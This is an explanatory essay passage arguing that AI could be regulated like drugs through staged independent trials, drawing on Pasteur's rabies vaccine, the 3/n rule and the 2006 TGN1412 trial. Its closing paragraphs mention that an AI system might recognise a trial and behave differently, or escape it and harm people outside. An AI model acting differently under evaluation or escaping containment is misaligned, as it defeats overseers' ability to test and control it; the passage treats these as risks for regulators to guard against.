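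Yudkowsky and Soares use rabies as an example of a disease that only a mature science can treat. But in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus, Louis Pasteur gave a rabies vaccine to a boy whom a rabid dog had bitten, and the boy survived. Pasteur had tested the vaccine on dogs and had a useful theory, that weakened germs can protect against a disease, but he was far from fully understanding rabies.

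Before a drug is widely used, the company developing it usually tests it on animals, then on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the 3/n rule used for software gives 95 per cent confidence that the harm affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Rarer harms appear only after approval, so regulators keep collecting reports and sometimes withdraw a drug.

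Knowing how a drug works can give false reassurance. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London took an antibody called TGN1412, whose designers knew which molecule it targeted on immune cells. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had not harmed monkeys. Within hours all six were critically ill, because some human immune cells carry that molecule and the matching cells in those monkeys do not. All six survived. The researchers had dosed them minutes apart, and European regulators now recommend waiting after the first person is dosed before dosing the next.

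A law for AI could follow this model by requiring independent trials before each wider release, without requiring a full theory of how the system works. It would be stricter than the AI companies' own policies, since a regulator would set the standard and could refuse approval. But drug trials work partly because a drug cannot recognise a trial and behave differently in it, whereas an AI system may be able to. A dangerous drug also harms only the people who take it, while a superintelligent system might escape from the trial and harm people outside it.

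Regulators could reduce the first problem by requiring evidence from inside the model, such as whether it still behaves well when researchers suppress its signs of recognising a test. For the second, they would need good evidence before the trial began that the system could not escape or do irreversible harm during it.
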